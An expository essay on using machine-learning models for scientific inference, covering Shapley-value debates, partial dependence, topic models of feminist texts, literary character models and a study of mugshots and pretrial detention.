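The average Portuguese grade is 12.55, so 10.46 is the predicted maths grade of a pupil who is average in Portuguese. The predicted maths grade rises by 0.77 for each additional point in Portuguese (the slope, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91). If the true relation is a straight line with well-behaved noise, Laura can learn a fact about the pupils from one number in the model. Freiesleben and colleagues call a model *elementwise representational* if each of its parts stands for something in the phenomenon in this way.

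She then trains a three-layer neural network on all the available features. The mean squared error on held-out pupils falls from 16.0 to 8.9, so a typical error falls from 4 grade points to about 3. Some of this improvement may come from the additional features rather than the network's more flexible form, because the linear model used only one feature.

The network's prediction is

σ₃(W₃ σ₂(W₂ σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃)

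where x is the list of features, the W's and b's are tables of fitted numbers, and each σ is a simple fixed operation. None of the fitted numbers has a counterpart in the school. A large weight in W₁ may push the predicted grade up, down or not at all, depending on the numbers in the later layers. The operations follow current fashion, and Laura chose three layers because that worked well.

The network's operation σ sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so we can double all the numbers that feed into one unit and halve the weights that lead out of it without changing any prediction. The size of a single weight therefore cannot measure anything about the pupils. Units are also hard to match with things in the world. Freiesleben and colleagues show a unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees.

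They conclude that only the network as a whole represents the phenomenon, through its predictions. To learn about the school, Laura has to analyse the complete function and ask only questions that have an answer in the school.

### Auditing a model and learning from it

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the auditor distrusts a model and compares it with something already known, such as a law, an ethical norm or the correct answers, while the scientist trusts it, at least for the moment, and hopes to learn something nobody knows yet. Scientists should therefore audit a model, and usually improve it several times, before drawing conclusions from it.

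The difference also affects which cases are worth running through the model. An auditor may want to know what a credit model does with a 19-year-old who has 30 years of work experience, because a typing error could produce such an applicant. A scientist learns nothing about borrowers from the answer, because no such borrower exists. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore consider methods unsuitable for scientific inference if they mix feature values at random. They place observational Shapley values among the methods that can support such inference.

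The bank's applicants and the auditor both need the answer to Radford and Joseph's first question, what the model learned. Inference in this sense is one way to answer their third question, what the model teaches about the world, but it does not answer their second, why the model learned what it did. For example, Laura can establish how the two grades are related without finding out why.

### From a question to a curve

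Freiesleben and colleagues divide inference into five steps. In the first, Laura turns her question into a formula. She wants to know the average maths grade, Y, among pupils with a given Portuguese grade, X_p, which she writes as E[Y given X_p].

Her second step is to ask whether even a perfect model could answer this. For squared error, the best possible model is m(X) = E[Y given X], the average maths grade among pupils who share all the same features. Laura's question mentions only one feature, so she has to average over the others:

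E[Y given X_p] = E[m(X) given X_p]

She can do this if she knows how the other features are distributed among pupils with each Portuguese grade. The question is then *identifiable*, meaning that the perfect model and this knowledge would be enough to answer it. Many questions are not identifiable, and no amount of data or computing would make them answerable.

In the third step, Laura applies the same operation to the network she actually has, m̂:

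g(x_p) = E[m̂(X) given X_p = x_p]

Freiesleben and colleagues call such an operation a *property descriptor*. It must give the right answer for the perfect model, and it must be continuous, so that a nearly perfect model gives a nearly right answer. This one is called *conditional partial dependence*, and plotting it for every Portuguese grade produces a curve. Conditional partial dependence is also the observational v(S) when S contains only the Portuguese grade.

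Ordinary partial dependence is the interventional counterpart. Suppose the network predicts a maths grade of 13 for pupils with 15 in Portuguese who have never failed a class, and 8 for those who have. Suppose 10 per cent of pupils with 15 in Portuguese have failed a class, compared with 30 per cent of all pupils. Laura needs the conditional curve to answer her question. At 15, it gives the average prediction for pupils who really have that grade, which is 0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 8 = 12.5. The ordinary curve instead uses the failure rate for the whole school and gives 0.7 × 13 + 0.3 × 8 = 11.5.

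The fourth step is to estimate the curve from a limited number of pupils. Laura averages the network's predictions over everyone with a given Portuguese grade. Because some grades are rare, she also adds six copies of the data, with every Portuguese grade raised or lowered by one, two or three points. Her reason is that pupils have good and bad days and teachers mark inconsistently. The copies are useful only if that is true, since they treat a pupil with a 12 as someone who could just as well have received a 9 or a 15.

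The fifth step is to measure the uncertainty, which has two sources. *Model error* arises because the network is not the perfect model, and *estimation error* arises because Laura averages over a finite number of pupils. She can see model error by training again on different samples and comparing the curves, and estimation error by changing which pupils she averages over. Most of the uncertainty in her example comes from model error.

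The curve rises clearly between Portuguese grades of about 8 and 17 and looks flatter outside that range. The confidence band is narrow there and wide outside it, because few pupils have very low or very high grades. Laura can therefore trust the rise. Without the band, she might also have concluded that the relation levels off at either end, but she has no good evidence for this.

The band may be too narrow. Calculating it requires assuming that the training method finds the perfect model on average, which nobody can test, and Freiesleben and colleagues note that repeated sampling from a single dataset can understate the variation. Laura could have skipped the network and averaged the real maths grades of pupils with each Portuguese grade, and Freiesleben and colleagues admit that their simplified example may not need machine learning. They recommend the approach for outcomes that are expensive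 to measure or lie in the future, where a model can fill gaps between the cases that researchers have observed.

### An association between grades

Even a perfect curve would describe only an association, so it would not show that extra lessons in Portuguese raise maths grades. Pupils who work hard or have educated parents may do well in both subjects, and such confounding is as much a problem for the curve as for the asthma term in the pneumonia model. The curve would be even less able to show whether a particular pupil who grew up speaking another language would have done better at maths with earlier help in Portuguese.

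Ordinary partial dependence can sometimes do better here, although it is the wrong tool for Laura's original question. Suppose a heating model for the imaginary city has both building size and caretaker among its features, and has correctly learned that only size matters. The conditional curve still rates buildings with caretakers as nearly three times as risky as those without, because most of them are large. The ordinary curve correctly shows that caretakers do not increase the risk. It applies the city's half-and-half mix of sizes to both groups, which gives each a risk of 17.5 per cent, the average of 30 per cent for large buildings and 5 per cent for small ones.

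This works because building size is the only confounder and the model includes it. As Freiesleben and colleagues explain, ordinary partial dependence then coincides with a standard formula for adjusting for confounders. This match fails if an important confounder is missing from the data, or if another feature is itself a result of the feature under study. For example, if better Portuguese helps pupils avoid failing classes, holding past failures fixed would hide part of the effect of Portuguese. So whether a curve shows an effect depends on causal knowledge that Laura cannot get from the network. "True to the data" is therefore an unfortunate name for the observational version if readers take it to mean that this version is always closer to the causes.

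### The dispute over versions in 2026

Researchers still disagree about which version of Shapley values to use, a dispute that Sarpong and Commey trace to work from around 2020. Dominik Janzing and colleagues recommended the interventional version for almost every purpose, because the observational one confuses association with causation. Kjersti Aas and colleagues preferred the observational version for risk management, because the interventional one depends on impossible cases. Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi counted four definitions in use and showed that they give different results even on simple examples. The pair advised that every paper state which one it calculates, and Sarpong and Commey endorse this advice.

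Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, calls the choice "not a settled matter" and argues that the two versions estimate different things. In his simulation, which is close to the worked example, the model is 2x₁ + x₃, and an unused feature x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. He measures how much each feature contributes to the variance of the predictions, which is 5 in total. The unused feature's share is 1.28 in the observational version and 0 in the interventional one. With 500 cases per run, x₂ was statistically significant in all 60 runs under the observational method and in 5 per cent of them under the interventional method.

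A significant result in the observational version is therefore not evidence that the model uses the feature. Gnasso still describes his results as valid statements about "model-internal feature use", which does not fit his own simulation. With correlated features, his confidence intervals also contained the true value in only 77 per cent of runs for x₁ and 70 per cent for x₂, when they should have done so in 95 per cent. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, he recommends reporting one importance for the whole group of correlated features, or estimating the uncertainty by resampling.

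Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, also reject the search for one correct definition. They ask what it means for a feature to have no importance, and find several answers. The feature might be unrelated to the outcome, add nothing once the other features are known, leave the model's output unchanged, or have no causal effect. A feature can be unimportant in one of these senses but not in another. For example, if X affects Y only through M, then X is a cause of Y but adds nothing to a prediction that already uses M.

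They also warn that a Shapley value of zero does not necessarily mean that a feature contributes nothing, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose the model in the worked example is changed to 2x₁ − (4/3)x₂, with the same correlation of 0.8 and the same case x₁ = x₂ = 1. The observational attribution of x₂ is then exactly zero, even though the model depends heavily on x₂. Learning x₂ before x₁ raises the expected output by about 0.27, and learning it after x₁ lowers the expected output by the same amount.

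*FADO* (2026) argues that neither version is enough for conclusions about the world, because both explain the fitted model and neither identifies the process that generated the data. The word "interventional" causes some of the confusion, since it refers to changing the model's inputs, not changing anything in the world. If x₁ influences x₂ in reality, the interventional version will combine values of the two that would not occur even if someone actually changed x₁.

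Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that the observational version can mislead even if the model is perfect. In their example, a doctor tests patients for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patients have eaten breakfast. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the amount of carbohydrate at breakfast and Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the others. Breakfast has no connection with diabetes in this example. Suppose two patients both have a reading of 125. If one had a breakfast with C = 100, the breakfast accounts for the whole rise above 85, and diabetes is very unlikely. If the other ate nothing, diabetes is the likely reason. A good model therefore lowers the predicted risk as C increases, and the observational Shapley values of C are negative for large breakfasts. A careless reader might conclude that a large breakfast protects against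 diabetes.

The negative values correctly describe what the model learned, because it does use breakfast to correct the glucose reading, but they are wrong as a description of what causes diabetes. Martin and Haufe propose a third version, which treats the other features as if someone had set their values from outside instead of observing them. Breakfast then gets no importance. But the calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, so a researcher must already know a good deal about the phenomenon to use it.

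People who work with attributions may prefer a version for other reasons. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the version that analysts rated clearest treats every unknown feature as independent of all the others, which produces even more impossible cases than the usual interventional version. An explanation that is easy to follow can also more easily become a folk theory.

Retraining causes a further problem for both the bank and the biologist. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it puts every feature above or below every other. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run can produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run a model that relies more on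 the second. A ranking that stays the same for both models must therefore be wrong about one of them or declare a tie. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found rankings that were unstable in this way in 68 per cent of them.

One of their examples is a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 training runs that differ only in the random seed, income can rank as the most important feature in about half and the debt ratio in the other half. American law requires lenders to give rejected applicants a reason, and here the reason would depend on the seed. It could still be the true reason for that applicant, because the bank used one particular model to make the decision. But if the reason given were income, that would not be evidence that income matters more than debt for whether people repay.

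Switching to observational Shapley values does not solve this if the two features have equal effects, because both then get nearly the same attribution and tiny differences between training runs decide which comes first. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models, which brings the share of reversals below 1 per cent but leaves features with equal effects tied. A biologist can test both tied genes, but a bank that has to name one main reason for a rejection must still look at the model that made the decision.

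## Novels and feminist organisations: using theory to decide what to look for in a model

Someone has to read a ranked list of genes and decide what the top entries have in common. Models of text also produce lists, usually of words that tend to occur together, and people can find a meaning in almost any list of words. Radford and Joseph think researchers should consult social theory before reading such lists, meaning scientific accounts of things such as race, class, family and institutions, and of how these affect each other. Researchers can then use technical tools to look inside a model and theory to decide "what to look at".

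One of their examples is race, which some theorists treat as a bundle of many things, including hairstyle and accent as well as skin colour. A researcher who knows this can test a model that classifies pictures of people for several of these things. The results can help show whether a bias comes from cultural norms among the people in the training pictures or from too few pictures of people with some skin tones.

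### Reading tea leaves

Researchers who have no such expectations and explain a model's output only after seeing it can easily end up with a folk theory. Radford and Joseph point out that there is always something to explain, because every model outputs something and some model will always beat the others on some measure. They compare explaining output this way to reading tea leaves, a phrase they take from an experiment on *topic models*.

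A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a weighted list of words. The researcher chooses the number of topics, and the software works out the lists based on which words occur in the same documents. Nelson (2017), in *Computational Grounded Theory*, imagines one document about suffrage, one about feminism and one about both. With enough documents like these, the software might produce one list headed by "suffrage", "franchise" and "vote" and another headed by "feminism", "theory" and "movement". The researcher then names the topics, and could easily give a tidy name to a list that means nothing.

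The usual test of a topic model is its held-out likelihood, which is how probable the model makes the words in documents it was not trained on. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether the topics also made sense to people. Mayhew (2013) describes their main task, *word intrusion*, in lecture slides. The researchers took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but probable in another. They shuffled the six words and asked people recruited online to pick out the intruder. For a topic from Nelson's feminist texts, the words might be "American", "gonorrhoea", "people", "Vietnam", "Vietnamese" and "war", and most people would pick "gonorrhoea" at once. If a topic's words have no clear connection, the intruder does not stand out, and people will find it by chance about one time in six.

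Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model and found, surprisingly, that models with a better held-out likelihood could have less meaningful topics. A researcher who picks the model with the best likelihood may therefore get topics that are harder to interpret.

However, word intrusion gives only limited protection against folk theories. It shows that people agree on which words belong together, but not that the researcher has named the topic correctly or knows why the writers used those words. A coherent list may even make a folk theory more tempting, because sensible stories about it are easier to tell.

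### Characters in novels

One way to avoid inventing an explanation for a model's results afterwards is to write down beforehand what a good model should find. David Bamman, Ted Underwood and Noah Smith did this in *A Bayesian Mixed Effects Model of Literary Character* (2014), a study of 15,099 English novels published between 1700 and 1899. Their model sorts characters into types using the words associated with them, such as words for what they do, what others do to them and what they own. It also estimates how much the author influences this vocabulary. Otherwise it might put all of Jane Austen's characters into one type because Austen wrote them.

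There is no set of correct answers for literary types, so the researchers tested the model against hypotheses drawn from what scholars know about how novelists of the period wrote. In the general form that Radford and Joseph give for these hypotheses, character X is more similar to character Y than either is to a third character, Z. A reader of Austen could predict, for example, that Wickham, the charming liar in *Pride and Prejudice*, is more like Willoughby in *Sense and Sensibility* than either is like Mr Darcy. The researchers wrote their hypotheses in November 2013 and presented the results the following June.

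A hypothesis of this form is easy to score. Three characters make three pairs, and the model matches the hypothesis if it puts X and Y closest together. A model that assigned similarities at random would match a third of the time, so a useful model has to do clearly better.

Such a test answers the interpretability question, because it compares the output with what experts expect. A single failure is ambiguous, since either the model or the expert could be wrong about Wickham. If the model fails on many comparisons that most critics would accept, it is more likely to be wrong than they are. Critics learn little about literature when the model passes, because they already believed the answers, but they gain a reason to take it seriously when it groups characters from novels that hardly anyone reads now. As with Laura's network for school grades, researchers need to check the model before they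 draw conclusions from it.

### Feminists in Chicago and New York

Laura Nelson, a sociologist, started from the data instead. Historians usually divide American feminism into a first wave, which ended around 1920, and a second, which began in the 1960s, and treat the politics of the two as distinct. Nelson argues that the city mattered more than the period. She compared a first-wave and a second-wave organisation in each of two cities: Hull House and the Chicago Women's Liberation Union in Chicago, and Heterodoxy and Redstockings in New York. Their publications came to about a million words.

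Nelson's method adapts *grounded theory*, in which sociologists develop categories as they read their material instead of choosing them beforehand. Critics complain that such readings are hard to reproduce and that researchers tend to notice whatever confirms their beliefs. Nelson therefore gives part of the work to a computer, in three steps.

The first step, *pattern detection*, reduces the texts to lists of words. One technique subtracts a word's share of one text from its share of another. If "suffrage" makes up 50 of the 750 words in one document and 5 of 750 in another, the difference is 6 percentage points. A common word such as "about" might occur 100 times in one and 95 times in the other, a difference of less than 1 point, so it does little to distinguish them. Nelson also fitted topic models with 20, 30, 40 and 50 topics. The 20-topic model combined car maintenance with sexually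 transmitted infections, and the 50-topic model split Hull House's classes into three topics. She chose 40 because those topics were distinct but general enough for her purposes.

Looking at the lists, she noticed that the New York words were often abstract ("history", "liberation", "feminist"), while the Chicago words tended to name concrete things ("hospital", "school", "Nixon"). She had not seen this when she read the texts sentence by sentence.

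In the second step, *pattern refinement*, Nelson went back to reading. The topic model gives each document a weight for every topic, so she could pick the ten documents that best represented each of the 12 main topics. One Hull House document describes how the city took over services that the house had started, including a playground and summer classes. Some 65 years later, the Chicago Women's Liberation Union advertised pregnancy tests at cost price. The New York writers were more interested in using individual women's experiences to make general claims about society. While reading, Nelson also found that the New York texts named more individuals and the Chicago texts more organisations.

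The third step, *pattern confirmation*, turns these impressions into measurements of the whole collection.

| Measurement | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| How general the nouns and verbs are, from a database in which "chair" is a kind of "furniture" | New York more general by 1.1% of the scale | A work by Kant and the Wikipedia page on Germany differ by 3% |
| How abstract the words are, from people's ratings of nearly 40,000 words | New York more abstract by 6% of the scale | The same two texts differ by 16% |
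| Names of individuals and organisations | New York: 2,775 individuals, 1,799 organisations | Chicago: 3,421 individuals, 5,567 organisations |

The differences in the first two rows are modest but statistically significant. The names differ more. Individuals make up 61 per cent of the names in New York and 38 per cent in Chicago. Nelson concludes that each city had its own *political logic*, which lasted from one wave to the next. Chicago feminists expected change to come through institutions and short-term goals, while New York feminists expected it to come from changing how individual women understood their lives.

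The measured differences between the texts could come from the kind of publication rather than the groups' politics. The Hull House texts come from its own bulletin, which would naturally mention classes, clubs and rooms. The Heterodoxy texts are articles from a political magazine, *The Masses*, and the Redstockings texts come from collections of feminist writing. Even two groups with identical politics would probably use more concrete words in a bulletin than in an essay. Nelson could reasonably reply that a group's choice of what to publish is part of its politics. Comparing bulletins with bulletins and essays with essays would show how much of the difference remains.

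The weights can also make one writer's concerns look like those of a whole movement. In the sample of documents that Nelson prints for the topic "movement history", all ten are sections of one Redstockings article, "The Power of History". Nelson also confirmed her patterns in the same texts that had suggested them, so the third step shows that the patterns run through this collection, but not that they hold for other feminists in the two cities. Publications from other organisations would provide a stronger test.

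### Combining several models

Radford and Joseph cite another part of Nelson's work as an example of building theory from several models. Using theories of social networks and of feminism, she modelled the ties within the feminist communities of the two cities and the connections between their ideas. New York's central ideas were closer to what people now call second-wave feminism, and its community was more densely connected, meaning that a larger share of the possible ties within it existed. As Radford and Joseph summarise it, Nelson argues that this density enabled New York feminists to set the movement's agenda in the 1960s and 1970s.

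This claim needs both models and a theory to connect them. A map of ideas can show that New York's ideas resemble those that later became famous, but not how they spread, and a map of ties contains no ideas. The theory is that a close-knit community can agree on a programme and promote it.

But two cities differ in many ways besides density. New York was also the centre of American publishing, which could have made its feminists famous even if they had hardly known each other. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need more cities, including some with a close-knit movement and few publishers.

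### Adding a part from a rival theory

Some social theories are precise enough to turn into a model directly. A researcher can then add a component from a competing theory and check whether the predictions improve. Radford and Joseph cite *Girls rule, boys drool* (Joseph, Wei and Carley, 2017), a study of stereotypes that combined a theory about the feelings people attach to social labels with one about how the labels relate to each other. The researchers checked their method with a prediction task and then applied it to 45,000 Twitter users who had posted about the deaths of Michael Brown and Eric Garner.

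In *Friend or Foe*, Joseph and Morgan (2021) later compared the two kinds of theory more directly. They asked 78 Americans to label people in short scenes. One question was whether Ethel, who is attacking an enemy, is a bully or a grandmother.

*Affect control theory*, from sociology, gives every person and action in such a scene three scores, for how good, how powerful and how active people feel it to be. A scene with an actor, an action and a target therefore has nine scores. Events change these impressions, so that a grandmother who attacks someone seems less kind than grandmothers in general. The theory measures how surprising a scene is by its *deflection*:

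d = Σ (fⱼ − τⱼ)²

Here fⱼ is one of the nine scores before the event and τⱼ is the same score afterwards. People should prefer the label that makes the scene less surprising. Joseph and Morgan turn this into a probability of choosing label a over label b:

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(d_a − d_b))

Suppose the deflection is 2 if Ethel is a bully and 5 if she is a grandmother. The theory then predicts that 95 per cent of people will choose "bully".

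That calculation makes little use of the fact that Ethel is an old-fashioned name. The rival theory, from cognitive psychology, represents labels and traits as a network in which one concept can activate or suppress another. "Ethel" activates "old", which activates "grandmother". But the version Joseph and Morgan tested can't predict who is more likely to attack an enemy if the scene gives no name.

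The combined model adds deflections for traits and for associations, each with its own weight, to the deflection for feelings. If calling Ethel a bully adds 2 points of deflection because of her age, the total for "bully" rises to 4, against 5 for the alternative, and the predicted share for "bully" falls to 73 per cent.

| Average error, in percentage points | All 40 questions | Feelings differ little, but traits or associations help | No information on traits or associations |
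|---|---|---|---|
| Affect control theory | 24.3 | 50.6 | 11.9 |
| Network theory, fitted to the answers | 23.0 | 18.0 | 24.2 |
| Combined model | 10.9 | | |

Each theory does well where the other lacks information, and the combined model cuts the overall error by more than half. This is good evidence that feelings alone do not determine which labels people choose, but weaker evidence that people combine the two kinds of information as the model does. Joseph and Morgan designed the scenes to bring out each theory's strengths and weaknesses, and they note that the combined model did not clearly improve on the others where both kinds of information were present.

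The comparison may also exaggerate how much the added parts contribute. An error of 50.6 points is worse than predicting an even split on every question, which could never miss by more than 50. Affect control theory was making confident predictions from small differences in feeling. In the combined model, Joseph and Morgan used the survey to estimate how much weight feelings should have, but they didn't do this when they tested affect control theory alone. Some of the improvement could therefore come from reducing the weight on feelings. Fitting that weight for affect control theory alone, before adding the other parts, would show how much the rival theory contributes.

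### Theory first or data first

A researcher who decides beforehand what to look for may overlook other patterns. The political scientists Justin Grimmer, Margaret Roberts and Brandon Stewart therefore recommend an "agnostic" approach, which does not assume that any one model or set of categories is correct and uses data to discover concepts as well as test them. Nelson's study supports this approach. The accepted history of feminism predicts that organisations from the same wave will resemble each other, so a researcher could have tested only for differences between the waves, found a few, and never thought to compare the cities.

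*Computational grounded theory revisited* (2022) objects that Nelson's approach lets the computer lead. It argues that the approach wrongly assumes that topic models and similar methods find natural clusters of meaning, that a researcher can understand texts after reading only a little of them, and that indirect checks are enough to validate a measurement. The first criticism seems unfair to Nelson, who writes that there are many reasonable ways to group the same texts and that no objective method can pick the best. The other two are stronger, because ten documents per topic is a small sample and a score for abstract words only indirectly measures what somebody believes about political change.

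To reduce the danger of blindness, Radford and Joseph propose using several competing theories and writing down what the results would look like if each were true. This would have worked for the feminist texts if somebody had proposed in advance that the city might matter more than the wave, but it cannot help with an idea that nobody has had yet. Nelson also wants to keep theory. *From Ends to Means*, which she co-wrote, stresses theory's central role and describes computational methods as a means of answering questions that come from theory.

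The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest, and whether a hypothesis comes before or after exploring the data matters less than whether it is tested on new data. A researcher can explore half of a collection, write down the patterns as hypotheses, and test them on the other half. The halves should contain different organisations, because two sections of one article are hardly independent evidence. The hypotheses about novels didn't need this split, because they came from literary scholarship, not the model.

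Computers appeal to researchers in this field largely because close reading takes so long. Alqazlan, Fang and colleagues (2025) start from that problem in *A novel, human-in-the-loop computational grounded theory framework for big social data*, and propose a version of Nelson's method that keeps people involved in the analysis. Language models could take over more of the work, because they can read every document, sort it into categories and suggest a theory to explain the result. Researchers can check the sorting against a sample coded by hand. The suggested theory needs more care, because a language model can produce a fluent explanation for almost any list of words, even a jumbled one.

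A language model's output also reflects theory, although nobody has chosen which theory. Its training text probably includes many histories that divide feminism into two waves, so it may divide Nelson's documents the same way even if another division is more important. Researchers could test for this by removing dates and organisations' names before asking the model to group the documents, and by putting false dates on some documents to see whether the groups change.

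## Judges and mugshots: turning a prediction into a testable hypothesis

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained a neural network to predict from a mugshot whether the defendant would be held in jail until trial. The dating-site classifier predicted something about the people in the photographs, whereas this network predicted what judges would decide about them. Nelson had decided for herself what the words on her lists had in common, but Ludwig and Mullainathan asked people outside the research team to say what the network was responding to.

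### How much the face predicts

In the United States, a judge usually decides within two days of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan downloaded records of 81,166 arrests made between January 2017 and January 2020 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. More than 51,000 remained after they dropped unsuitable cases, such as those with no photograph. They trained their models on 22,696 arrests and reported results for 9,604 others, 23.3 per cent of which led to detention.

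One model used the charge, criminal record, age and gender, while a neural network used only the pixels of the mugshot. A weighted average of the two had an AUC of 0.780, and the network alone had 0.625. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the network alone achieved (0.625 − 0.5)/(0.780 − 0.5), or 45 per cent, of the combined model's improvement over guessing. Measured by R², the share is 0.03 out of 0.11, or 27 per cent. Defendants in the top quarter of the network's predictions were 20.4 percentage points more likely to be detained than those in the bottom quarter. Detention rates for people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes differed by only 4.8 points.

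Because a face also reveals gender and approximate age, the 45 per cent figure doesn't measure how much a photograph adds to a file that already records them. An R² of 0.03 means that the network leaves nearly all the variation in judges' decisions unexplained.

The network could have rediscovered what psychologists already knew about faces. To test this, Ludwig and Mullainathan paid people to rate the photographs for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Together with age, gender and race, these ratings predicted detention with an R² of 0.016, about half the network's 0.033. The researchers also paid people to guess which of two defendants a judge had detained, in case people knew something they couldn't put into words. When the pairs were matched on gender, race and age, the guessers were right 51.4 per cent of the time. When the researchers added the guesses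 and all the known factors to the network's prediction, R² rose only to 0.038, and the coefficient on the prediction fell only from 0.70 to 0.62. These comparisons leave out the charge and the criminal record, but they are good evidence that the network found something in the face that was not on the psychologists' list.

### From a saliency map to a pair of faces

Researchers often use a *saliency map*, a heat map like the ones in the dating-site study, to find out which parts of an image a network uses. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried one on a network that predicts age, a trait that anybody can recognise. Age shows in almost every part of a face, so the map highlighted almost everything. Even a sharper map would leave out the direction of the effect, so a researcher would have to supply the rest of the hypothesis. For example, a map might show that whiskers help to distinguish cats from dogs,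 but not whether longer whiskers make an animal look more like a cat.

They therefore altered the faces themselves. The simplest method changes each pixel in whichever direction raises the prediction, but most combinations of pixels are not faces, and the result soon stops looking like one. To prevent this, they trained a *generative adversarial network*, a pair of networks trained against each other. One turns a list of numbers into a synthetic mugshot, and the other classifies mugshots as synthetic or real. After enough training, almost any list produces a realistic face, and similar lists produce similar faces.

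The software starts from a random list and changes it in small steps that raise or lower the predicted risk of detention. In one example, the predicted risk ranges from 13 to 41 per cent. The faces at the two ends differ mainly in whatever changes the network's prediction, whereas two real defendants would also differ in many ways that have nothing to do with detention.

The researchers first checked this method on age. Participants who were told only that the faces differed in some hidden feature learned to pick the older one 97.8 per cent of the time, and 81.5 per cent of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

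### Strangers name the difference

If Ludwig and Mullainathan had studied the detention pairs themselves, they could not have known whether an idea came from the network or from their own imaginations. They compare the danger to a Rorschach test, in which people find meaning in ink blots. So they recruited 54 people online, showed each of them 50 pairs, and asked them to guess which defendant in each pair was more likely to be detained. The participants did not know what to look for, but they received feedback, and a small payment for each correct answer. At first they did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67 per cent of the time.

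The participants then described the differences in their own words, and three assistants who did not know the findings sorted the descriptions into categories. Nearly 40 per cent of the participants mentioned how well-groomed the defendant was.

Forty per cent of the participants could still have been wrong, so a separate group of 343 people rated about 33,000 real mugshots for grooming on a nine-point scale. The ratings correlated with the network's predictions for the same photographs, which would be unlikely if the participants had misread the pairs.

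To find a second trait, the researchers matched each detained defendant with a released one who had the same grooming score, and trained a new predictor on these pairs. Grooming could no longer help it predict, so the new synthetic faces differed mostly in other ways. Another 52 people commented on these faces, and about 22 per cent of their comments referred to a heavier, wider or rounder face. Defendants who are well-groomed or have heavier faces are more likely to be released.

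| Measurement | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rate, top quarter compared with bottom quarter | 5.5 points lower | 7 points lower |
| Change in detention rate per standard deviation of the trait | −2.0 points | −2.8 points |
| The same, allowing for the other trait, demographics, known facial judgements and people's guesses | −1.0 point | −2.6 points |
| Share of the variation in the network's predictions | 2.5% | 3.8% |
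| Share of the variation in judges' decisions | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The third row shows that the evidence is much stronger for heavy faces than for grooming. Controlling for everything else halves the effect of grooming, which is then no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level. This test may be too strict, because well-groomed people also look more competent, so controlling for competence removes some of the effect of grooming.

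Together, the two traits explain 6 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions. Adding demographics, the known facial judgements and people's guesses raises this to 27 per cent. Some of the rest is probably noise, since the two traits account for less than a fifth of the network's ability to predict real decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan could have repeated the procedure to look for a third trait, but stopped at two because they wanted to demonstrate the method.

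They also interviewed 15 staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society to find out whether people who work in the courts already knew about the traits. When asked how judges decide, none of the staff mentioned the defendant's appearance, apart from race. After looking at mugshots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. The staff predicted detention about as well as the network. Each had an R² of about 0.017 on 360 forecasts, and combining the two raised it to 0.034, so they were using largely different information. This supports the claim that the traits are new, although the sample is small and includes no judges.

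### Which step answers which question

| Step | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Train the network and test it on new arrests | Interpretability: how well it learned |
| Alter faces to raise or lower the prediction | Interpretability: what changes its output |
| Let outsiders name the difference | Interpretability: a proposed answer in words |
| Have others rate real photographs, and compare the ratings with the network's predictions | Interpretability: whether the proposed answer is faithful |
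| Compare the ratings with judges' decisions | Theory-building: a new association in the world |
| Look for confounders and run experiments | Explainability: why faces and detention go together |

The hypothesis about judges appears only in the fifth step. The earlier results describe the network, which makes many mistakes, and grooming might have correlated only with those mistakes. An attribution could not have revealed whether it did, because it assigns numbers to the pixels of one photograph, and the same pixel in another photograph may show an ear instead of a cheek. A stranger can rate how well-groomed someone looks in any photograph, in another county or in a courtroom, so researchers can test whether grooming matters there and may find that it doesn't.

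Among defendants for whom the network makes the same prediction, those with heavier faces are still less likely to be detained. The human ratings of facial heaviness therefore contain information about detention that the network's output lacks, and even a perfect description of the network could not have supplied it.

The procedure can find only features that participants already have words for and that the image generator has learned to vary. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that a method of this kind cannot discover a wholly new concept, as gravity once was.

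### Does the face cause the decision?

Poverty may confound the link between grooming and detention. Ludwig and Mullainathan count defendants as released if the judge let them go without bail or if they paid their bail within three days of the arrest. A poor defendant may look unkempt and also be unable to pay, so grooming could predict detention even if judges ignored it. The judge also hears from the police and the lawyers, and the data don't include what they say.

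The two traits still predicted detention after the researchers controlled for drug charges and for ratings of mental health and socioeconomic status. But those ratings came from the same mugshots, and a photograph is a poor indicator of whether someone can afford bail. Data on bail amounts and on who failed to pay would be a better test.

Judges might also treat the face as a sign of risk, which the law would allow. When the network's prediction rises by 10 percentage points, the detention rate rises by 7.0. When a defendant's estimated risk of rearrest rises by 10 points, the detention rate rises by 6.1. If judges used faces only to judge this risk, defendants whose predictions differ by 10 points would have to differ in risk by 11.4 points. Among released defendants, the difference was 6.1 points. Nobody can observe how many jailed defendants would have been rearrested, but the relation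 between prediction and risk would have to be nearly five times as strong among them as among released defendants to bring the overall difference to 11.4 points.

Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the network has detected errors by judges. This conclusion seems a little premature, because the calculation leaves out flight risk. Rearrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, since the police may react to faces too.

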